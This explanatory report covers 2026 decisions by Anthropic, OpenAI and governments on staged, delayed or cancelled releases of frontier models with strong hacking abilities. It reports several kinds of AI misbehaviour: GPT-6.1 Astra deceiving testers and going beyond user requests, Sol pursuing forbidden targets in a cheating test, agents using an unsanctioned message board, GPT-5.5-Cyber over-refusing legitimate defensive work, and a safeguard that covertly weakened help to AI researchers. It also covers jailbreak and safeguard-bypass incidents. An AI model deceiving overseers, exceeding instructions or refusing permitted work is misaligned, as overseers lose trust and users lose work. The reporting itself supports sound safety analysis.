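Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had assessed the risks from weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, and it judged the overall catastrophic risk low. It thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic decided on 7 April 2026 to withhold the model from general sale mainly because of its results in cybersecurity. The policy has no threshold for cybersecurity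 and did not require the company to hold the model back.

The standard tests were no longer much use, because Mythos Preview solved every exercise in a set of 35 hacking challenges in all ten attempts. A test built from real flaws in the Firefox browser was more informative. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned such flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred tries. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes and five tries at each, and the model reliably worked out which flaws were most useful and built attacks on them. It could exploit four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, so the attacks the model built were only parts of a real attack.

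Anthropic had also used the model to look for flaws in widely used software. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

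Mythos Preview was less impressive against good defences. Outside testers found that it was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but nobody was defending the network. The model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox. Anthropic therefore had strong evidence that the model could find flaws at scale, and weaker evidence that it could attack a well-defended organisation. The evidence that it could find flaws was enough to justify caution, because an attacker could use those flaws and carry out the rest of the attack without the model.

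### Project Glasswing

Anthropic let defenders use the model first, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

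Anthropic monitored the partners but did not block them. It used classifiers to look for three kinds of activity: uses that are almost never legitimate, such as writing computer worms; risky work with some legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits; and common work that could cause harm, such as searching for software flaws. Much defensive work falls into the last two groups, so blocking it would have prevented the work the partners were given access to do. Safety therefore depended heavily on choosing the right partners and on those partners preventing anyone else from using the model.

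A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the first day of its limited release, and kept using it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor. The group still had access two weeks later.

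The group was reportedly not using the model for cybersecurity. That limited the harm and may explain why monitors designed to detect hacking didn't expose the group. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. As far as anyone has reported, the group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Even so, one careless contractor with a login can let unauthorized people use a model in limited release.

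Anthropic still expanded the project, announcing on 2 June about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

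### From selected users to everyone

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. This general release came nine weeks after the limited one.

The two statements are compatible, because on 2 June Anthropic was describing safeguards that were both strong and precise, and the ones Fable 5 launched with were strong but imprecise. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists were affected more, because most biology questions, including harmless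 ones, went to the older model.

Anthropic deliberately launched with a broad biology classifier. It later explained that waiting for a better one would have delayed general access by weeks or months, and that it rewrote and narrowed the classifier after launch. This tradeoff is sensible if the broad classifier catches the dangerous requests, because it inconveniences users with harmless questions, who still get an answer from a capable model.

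Before the launch, outside researchers were offered rewards for breaking the safeguards and spent more than 1,000 hours trying. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Business customers who had been promised that their data would not be stored lost that protection when using these models.

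One safeguard let the model give people developing frontier AI models weaker help without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

The general release then stopped for almost three weeks. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed nothing dangerous, because several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

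When Anthropic released Fable 5, it gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Anthropic released version 5.2 the same way.

The public can now use the model itself, and Anthropic restricts a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the generally available Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on one cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%. If somebody finds a universal jailbreak for a public model, vetting users for the restricted one won't help much.

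### How the tiers work now

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement differently. It offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. On 10 August it reorganised these into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists.

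The Blue tier removes the outer filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses many requests because of its training. The Red tier gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models comply with requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. Ordinary Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests, Sol under Blue with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. Blue is meant for reviewing code and investigating attacks rather than this kind of work, so anyone who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable will probably need Red.

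OpenAI added another step for Astra. In its September post, it planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would at first hinder defenders more than it wanted. The post gave no date or test result that would determine when Blue users would get access.

By late November, OpenAI had widened access to its older models but kept tighter restrictions on its latest. According to the company, Blue users receive looser safeguards on Astra only if their organisation also has approval for Red. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, they need Red itself.

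Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three on 6 October and moved Glasswing members into the highest. The two companies' current tiers compare roughly as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Looser safeguards for defensive work, mostly on models before Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Looser safeguards on Astra and later models, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
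| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | Use of OpenAI's newest specialised model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

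Vetting gets stricter with each tier. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide, individuals are asked for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. For Red Team Access, an organisation must run background checks, control which devices its staff use and show evidence of real security work. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no deadline. In every tier, Anthropic bans some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and can withdraw access when it sees a violation.

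OpenAI also verifies identities, monitors use and requires applicants to attest that their work is authorised. Since 1 September it has required individual members to log in with a physical security key. This makes a stolen password much less useful, though it does not stop a legitimate user from sharing what the model produced.

A company can also let more customers benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can steer the model. A user who receives only a finished report can't do that. But a list of flaws is still valuable to an attacker,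 so the tool is safe only if customers scan their own code.

### How much of a lead defenders get

Glasswing found flaws much faster than they could be repaired. By 22 May, six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 rated serious. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* article reports that reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90% of those as real.

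Anthropic knew of repairs for only about 6% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, relays the company's figures of 1,596 flaws reported to the maintainers of 281 projects and 97 known repairs. The count came early, since maintainers usually have around 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it excludes repairs partners made in their own products. But Fable 5 went on general sale only 18 days after the count. If its safeguards had been weak, attackers would have had the same tool while most of the reported open-source flaws were still unfixed.

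How long defenders keep their lead also depends on other developers. Anthropic expected in June that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity less than five months after Glasswing began, but it restricted those abilities too, so defenders kept some of their lead. They would lose it much faster if a developer published the weights of a similar model.

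Limited use taught the companies things they could not easily have learned in a laboratory. Anthropic learned that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slow part of security work, and it shifted its support towards those tasks. Researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate work. The model complied with only 57.3% of a set of advanced requests, compared with 95.0% for its successor. Many defenders had the same trouble with other companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

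Releasing Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners taught Anthropic less about whether its safeguards would withstand public use, because the partners had no reason to attack safeguards that weren't blocking them. Anthropic planned to try its new classifiers on a less dangerous Opus model, and it ran its reward programme for jailbreaks on models already on general sale. Both were better preparation for releasing Fable 5 than the partners' use of Mythos Preview. Keeping a model with friendly users for longer won't necessarily teach a company much more about how hostile users will behave.

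### Who gets in first

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes another drawback. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models, which two AI companies control. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were on Glasswing's first list, while their smaller competitors had to wait. According to the headline in Tech Brew (2026), forum users who got in without permission had access before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

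A good reason to start Glasswing with large firms is that one repair to a browser or operating system protects everyone who uses it. This is a weaker reason for favouring one security vendor over another. Starting with large firms also does little for a hospital or small company whose own software nobody has checked.

The current rules are more open but still favour established organisations. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, among other requirements. These are reasonable ways to keep out a criminal with a new shell company, but they also exclude some honest newcomers. Anthropic has tried to offset this by offering $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and by letting partners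 build Mythos 5 into products that smaller organisations can buy, though those buyers still depend on firms that Anthropic has approved.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing. For now, each company decides who qualifies for its own models, although the US government helps review Anthropic's highest tier.

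## Postponing or cancelling a general release

Staged access lets a company sell most of a model while restricting its riskiest abilities, but sometimes a company decides the public shouldn't have the new model at all yet. OpenAI postponed two general releases between July 2025 and September 2026 and then cancelled a third. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped putting new frontier models on general sale.

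### OpenAI's open-weight model

In early summer 2025, OpenAI planned to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It delayed the launch twice, only the second time for safety reasons. The first delay came on 10 June, when Altman moved the launch to "later this summer" because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", as Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI's open model is delayed*.

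A month later, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman put it off again and gave no new date. OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reports that Altman delayed the launch because the company could not take the weights back once it had released them.

A safety case is therefore harder to make for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. The developer can't count on classifiers or account bans, so it has to show that the model isn't too dangerous even after a skilled attacker has retrained it. It also has to leave some margin for attack methods nobody has thought of yet.

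OpenAI tested this by acting as the attacker, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating biological threats, and in hacking, using capture-the-flag exercises. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not by enough to add much to what those models could already do.

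OpenAI released two versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, about three weeks after the date it abandoned in July. The tests gave the company better evidence about the model. That is the main benefit a short delay can bring for open weights, since most safeguards added at that stage would not remain in place after users downloaded the weights.

The evidence was fairly good, because OpenAI has better training tools than nearly any attacker and still failed to make the model highly dangerous. But attackers have years to try, and their methods keep improving. The comparison with other open models is less reassuring, because every developer could use it to justify releasing a model slightly more dangerous than the last one.

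### GPT-6 Astra and the 27 days

OpenAI never announced a planned launch date for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't say how late it was. On 7 August 2026, the company told Axios that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability and would expand its testing and security before any release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days later.

The delay could have been longer than 27 days, because the training pause after the Hugging Face incident had already held up some work on Astra. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The delay could also have been shorter, because OpenAI would have needed some of those 27 days to prepare the launch anyway.

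After the extra testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra's hacking ability was Critical. It reported on 1 September that, besides breaking into a browser, Astra had combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. Astra had also found and used two unknown flaws during a test meant to cover about 20 known ones.

The release came only two days after that announcement. OpenAI had been preparing since early August for the possibility that Astra was Critical, so confirming the rating did not add new tasks. The company had already decided that the safeguards were good enough by the time it told the public about the rating.

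OpenAI strengthened two sets of protections before the launch. The first set guards against people who want to use Astra for attacks. OpenAI used new training techniques to make the model's refusals harder to get around, and it made the model stricter with accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. It also uses more context than before when monitoring those accounts, which matters because an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless.

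The second set guards against harmful actions by Astra itself, which can happen even when the user's request is innocent. OpenAI extended a version of its internal monitoring to customers. When the monitoring system stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

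### What Astra's results can show

OpenAI gave two main results to support the release. In the first test, it used jailbreaks to try to get forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

That is a large improvement, though an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one answer. For Sol, the chance would be above 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one trick may also resist similar ones. OpenAI also has classifiers and account monitoring to catch some of what the model lets through, and it needs them even with a refusal rate above 90% because attackers can keep trying.

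The second result, on cheating, comes from the test OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the July incident. Sol pursued forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none, and Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI ran the test in a simulation where its safeguards monitored activity but didn't block anything, so the result measures the models' own behaviour, not the protection customers get.

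Both results compare Astra with an older model, so they can't show how much difference the delay made. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the same tests on an early August snapshot of Astra and on the released version.

Astra had finished pretraining before OpenAI could test its hacking ability, so the part of the improvement that came from better pretraining data must predate 7 August. The delay probably did more for the outer protections, such as customer monitoring and jailbreak testing, which staff can still improve once a model exists.

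OpenAI also added caveats after the launch. In a change log dated 9 September, it said it had clarified how the cheating test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident, which matters because training on similar situations could make the result look better than it should. OpenAI also wrote that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and referred readers to the evidence that Astra can recognise tests.

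The system card also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI released the model nonetheless.

OpenAI let businesses use Astra before its other customers so that the businesses could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But a few days' head start gives a large organisation little time to find and repair flaws in its software.

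### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond a user's request without asking for further directions. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing.

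The second fault is closely related to the model's expected appeal. According to Gangwar, people expected GPT-6.1 to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. A model that rarely stops to ask questions is convenient when it understands the task, but it can do much more damage when it doesn't. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks alone could plausibly encourage both the skill and the fault. OpenAI had already seen a similar problem in the long-running model whose internal use it paused earlier in the year.

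Deception is an especially difficult problem for a company that bases its releases on tests, because if a model misleads its testers, they have less reason to trust its other results, including good ones. Extra safeguards against malicious customers wouldn't help much, because the model could also give a false account of its work to an honest customer who asked for something harmless.

Since launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had monitored customers' tasks and could stop a model that seemed to be acting without permission. The company could have released GPT-6.1 and relied on this monitoring to catch the worst behaviour, but it cancelled the model. That fits what it wrote on 1 September, that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment". The decision is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's alignment standard can stop a product, because the company gave up a planned launch over the model's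 behaviour.

It also shows that one version's results can be a poor guide to the next version's. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its permissions much better than Sol did. The next Astra then failed because it overstepped its instructions. If GPT-6.1 came out of the large training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, the stricter requirements for that run did not prevent the faults, though the later checks caught them before release.

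Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and when it shipped a model to users. That is the right aim, since cancelling a launch doesn't by itself stop the company's staff from using the model.

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after a newspaper had reported it. It had not publicly promised a release date, so it had no missed deadline to explain. Companies may have dropped other models for safety reasons without anyone outside noticing. They may also have released models with similar faults after judging them barely acceptable.

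### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers got their next Astra model between 17 and 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended launch date.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1, and GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. This made the cancellation easier for OpenAI than withholding its only new model would have been.

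A later release date doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the faults. The most useful evidence would be scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests of deception and of staying within a user's instructions. Comparing GPT-6.2 with the original GPT-6 Astra would show only whether the new model was at least as well behaved as one already on sale. A high score could also mean that GPT-6.2 had learned to behave well only in tests, which is a more serious possibility than usual because the previous version had tried to deceive its testers.

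GPT-6.2 was worse at resisting jailbreaks. Malicious users exploit that weakness, whereas GPT-6.1's faults were in the model's own behavior, so a company can improve one while making the other worse. OpenAI evidently thought it could manage the jailbreak problem by changing the model's refusals, but it had treated deception as a reason not to release at all.

This difference is defensible. If a customer jailbreaks a hosted model, the company can still detect and stop the misuse in other ways, such as classifiers and account bans. Deception, however, weakens the evidence the company uses to decide whether its model is safe. But without a published minimum score for either problem, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard that GPT-6.1 failed or a slightly different one.

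### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic's most recent delay was broader, because it applied to new frontier models in general. Amodei disclosed it in the 30 November essay in which he also announced the later start to pretraining. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says the company had pushed back "some model launches" because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

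Amodei did not name the models or give their original dates. His stated reason for the pause concerned only the classifiers. In the news article *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described the purpose more broadly, as letting safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Unlike the six-week pretraining delay, the release pause has no announced length and ends when the classifiers are good enough.

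Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The pause may have begun after that release, or it may have applied only to more capable models. Fable 5.2 may also have been one of the late launches, released once its classifiers were ready while the pause continued for later models.

Nobody could have inferred the pause from the release schedule. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November, so a three-week gap was normal. Customers would see the effect only if several more weeks passed without a new model.

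### How good the classifiers must be

By the autumn, Anthropic had strong reasons to worry about misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues recall in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026) that in late 2025 suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and that Claude did most of the work. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals and political hackers running similar campaigns. Each more capable model is more useful to these groups, so a classifier that was adequate for one model may not be for the next.

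The same paper suggests how a company could measure this. In its method, Claude answers a user and then receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It reports whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words.

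On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. Anthropic has used the method since June and says it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

Even a 1% error rate creates a lot of work. At these rates, if 100 out of a million conversations were harmful, the method would flag about 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be harmful. Staff can manage this by reviewing the most urgent cases first.

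The 78% figure also depends on the stronger classifier being right. A harmful conversation that both systems miss doesn't count as a failure. This method reviews an answer after the model has given it, so it can help Anthropic find and ban an attacker but can't prevent the first harmful answer. A release standard would also need figures for the classifiers that block requests, preferably from tests by people trying to get past them.

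Anthropic had recently become better at that kind of testing. On 6 October it met its goal for automated attacks on its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company hoped this would eventually help it stay ahead of state-backed attackers. Stronger test attacks can make unchanged defences look worse. That may be part of why Anthropic decided its classifiers fell short, though the improved system tested biological weapons safeguards and the company's concerns may have been about hacking.

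The November pause was a stricter decision than the one Anthropic made in June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with an overly broad biology classifier. A classifier that blocks too much is annoying but safe, so a company can fix it after launch, whereas letting too many dangerous requests through is a reason to wait. The pause suggests either that Anthropic was worried about letting through dangerous requests, or that making the new models acceptably safe would have meant blocking so much that they were not worth selling.

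Amodei has not said what detection rate, error rate or test result would let the launches go ahead. Anthropic can therefore end the pause whenever its leaders are satisfied, and outsiders will have trouble judging whether the classifiers have improved enough. Anthropic could make that much easier, without revealing the attacks it tests against, by publishing the old and new classifiers' results on the same set of attacks.

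The pause still appeared to be in effect in early December. On 1 December, Anthropic's newsroom listed the models from 9 November as its newest, according to Rojas, and the company had not announced a date for the next general release.

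## Governments and outside evaluators in release timing

The companies made most of these decisions themselves, but outsiders can also affect release dates. Officials can ask a company to wait, and testers can report a problem, privately or publicly, and leave the company to decide how to respond. Blocking a release requires legal power, and no US agency has a general power to approve AI models before they go on sale. Even so, the US government restricted two leading models in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through a binding order and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through a request.

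### The GPT-5.6 delay

OpenAI began discussing the GPT-5.6 release with the Trump administration before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, and let officials preview what the model could do. On 24 June, Altman spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

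OpenAI agreed to a staggered release. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer.

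OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The company accepted the restriction as the best route to a wide release within weeks.

OpenAI's own rules did not require the wait. The company rated Sol below Critical in cybersecurity because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks.

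The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, then ran further tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI announced the launch date that night and released all three models on 9 July.

If OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June, the request delayed the general launch by 13 days. Some of that time was probably useful anyway, since OpenAI had planned to continue human red-teaming and to check whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. The reports of the clearance mention no fault found or fixed through the government's tests, so it is hard to say whether the extra tests made the release safer.

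The review also left a gap, because officials who review only models that are about to launch would not have looked at the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 July, the day of the reported clearance, OpenAI's agents were starting to use the unsanctioned message board that preceded that attack.

### Whether OpenAI had a choice

No law required the delay. OpenAI said it was responding to a request, and a White House official objected to the suggestion that the administration had given the company permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies".

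That is hard to reconcile with a commerce secretary who wanted the government to approve the model, or with a list of customers that officials had to clear. Both accounts can be true if officials had no legal power to withhold permission but OpenAI still had good reasons not to launch without it.

Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier was one such reason. The Commerce Department's export controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic had no way to enforce the ban, so it withdrew the models for everyone. OpenAI would have seen the risk of similar treatment even without a threat from officials.

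Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also called the system an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. A company can challenge a formal order in court if it can accept the delay, but it has much less to challenge when it has agreed to a request. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worry officials could use this freedom to favour some companies over others.

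### The executive order on AI testing

When the administration asked OpenAI to wait, it was still building a regular review process under an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. Trump had dropped an earlier draft hours before a planned signing on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the final version cut the government's proposed review window from 90 days to 30.

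The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

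The order allows for up to 30 days of access before a model's limited release, so the public might wait considerably longer. Some news reports, including Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, instead describe this as access 30 days before public release. A developer can offer less than 30 days or decline to take part, so the order doesn't require any wait.

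The order is also less of a barrier to licensing than some accounts suggest. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* says the order forbids the "FDA for AI", named after the US drug regulator, that some officials had talked about. The relevant clause states only that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so an agency can't use the order to demand a licence. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the order doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again.

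Quartz (2026) argued that the restrictions on GPT-5.6 went beyond the voluntary framework. The order already provided for officials to help choose early users. But in June there was no finished framework, and OpenAI could not look up which tests would end the restriction or how long they should take.

The White House's framework for evaluating AI models is still not public. Officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

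Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But the government could say how long a review normally takes and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the company or the government is responsible for a model's delay.

### What the law requires before release

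Laws in California, New York and the European Union regulate what a company must assess and disclose more than when it can release a model.

| Rules | Main duties before or at release | Fixed waiting time | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the new model, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments | None | Nobody under this law; the state can seek fines |
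| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish much the same material | None | Nobody under this law; the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and notify the European Commission | None | The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU code of practice, which companies choose to sign | Give the EU's AI Office a safety report, and proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable | None | The company, under criteria it has set |

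Under SB 53, a large developer can publish its report on the same day as the model, so this requirement delays a release only if the report isn't ready. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which makes any promise there to delay a dangerous model enforceable. But the state can enforce only what the company has promised, and the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

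In June 2025, New York legislators passed a bill that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed on a version without the ban, closer to California's law.

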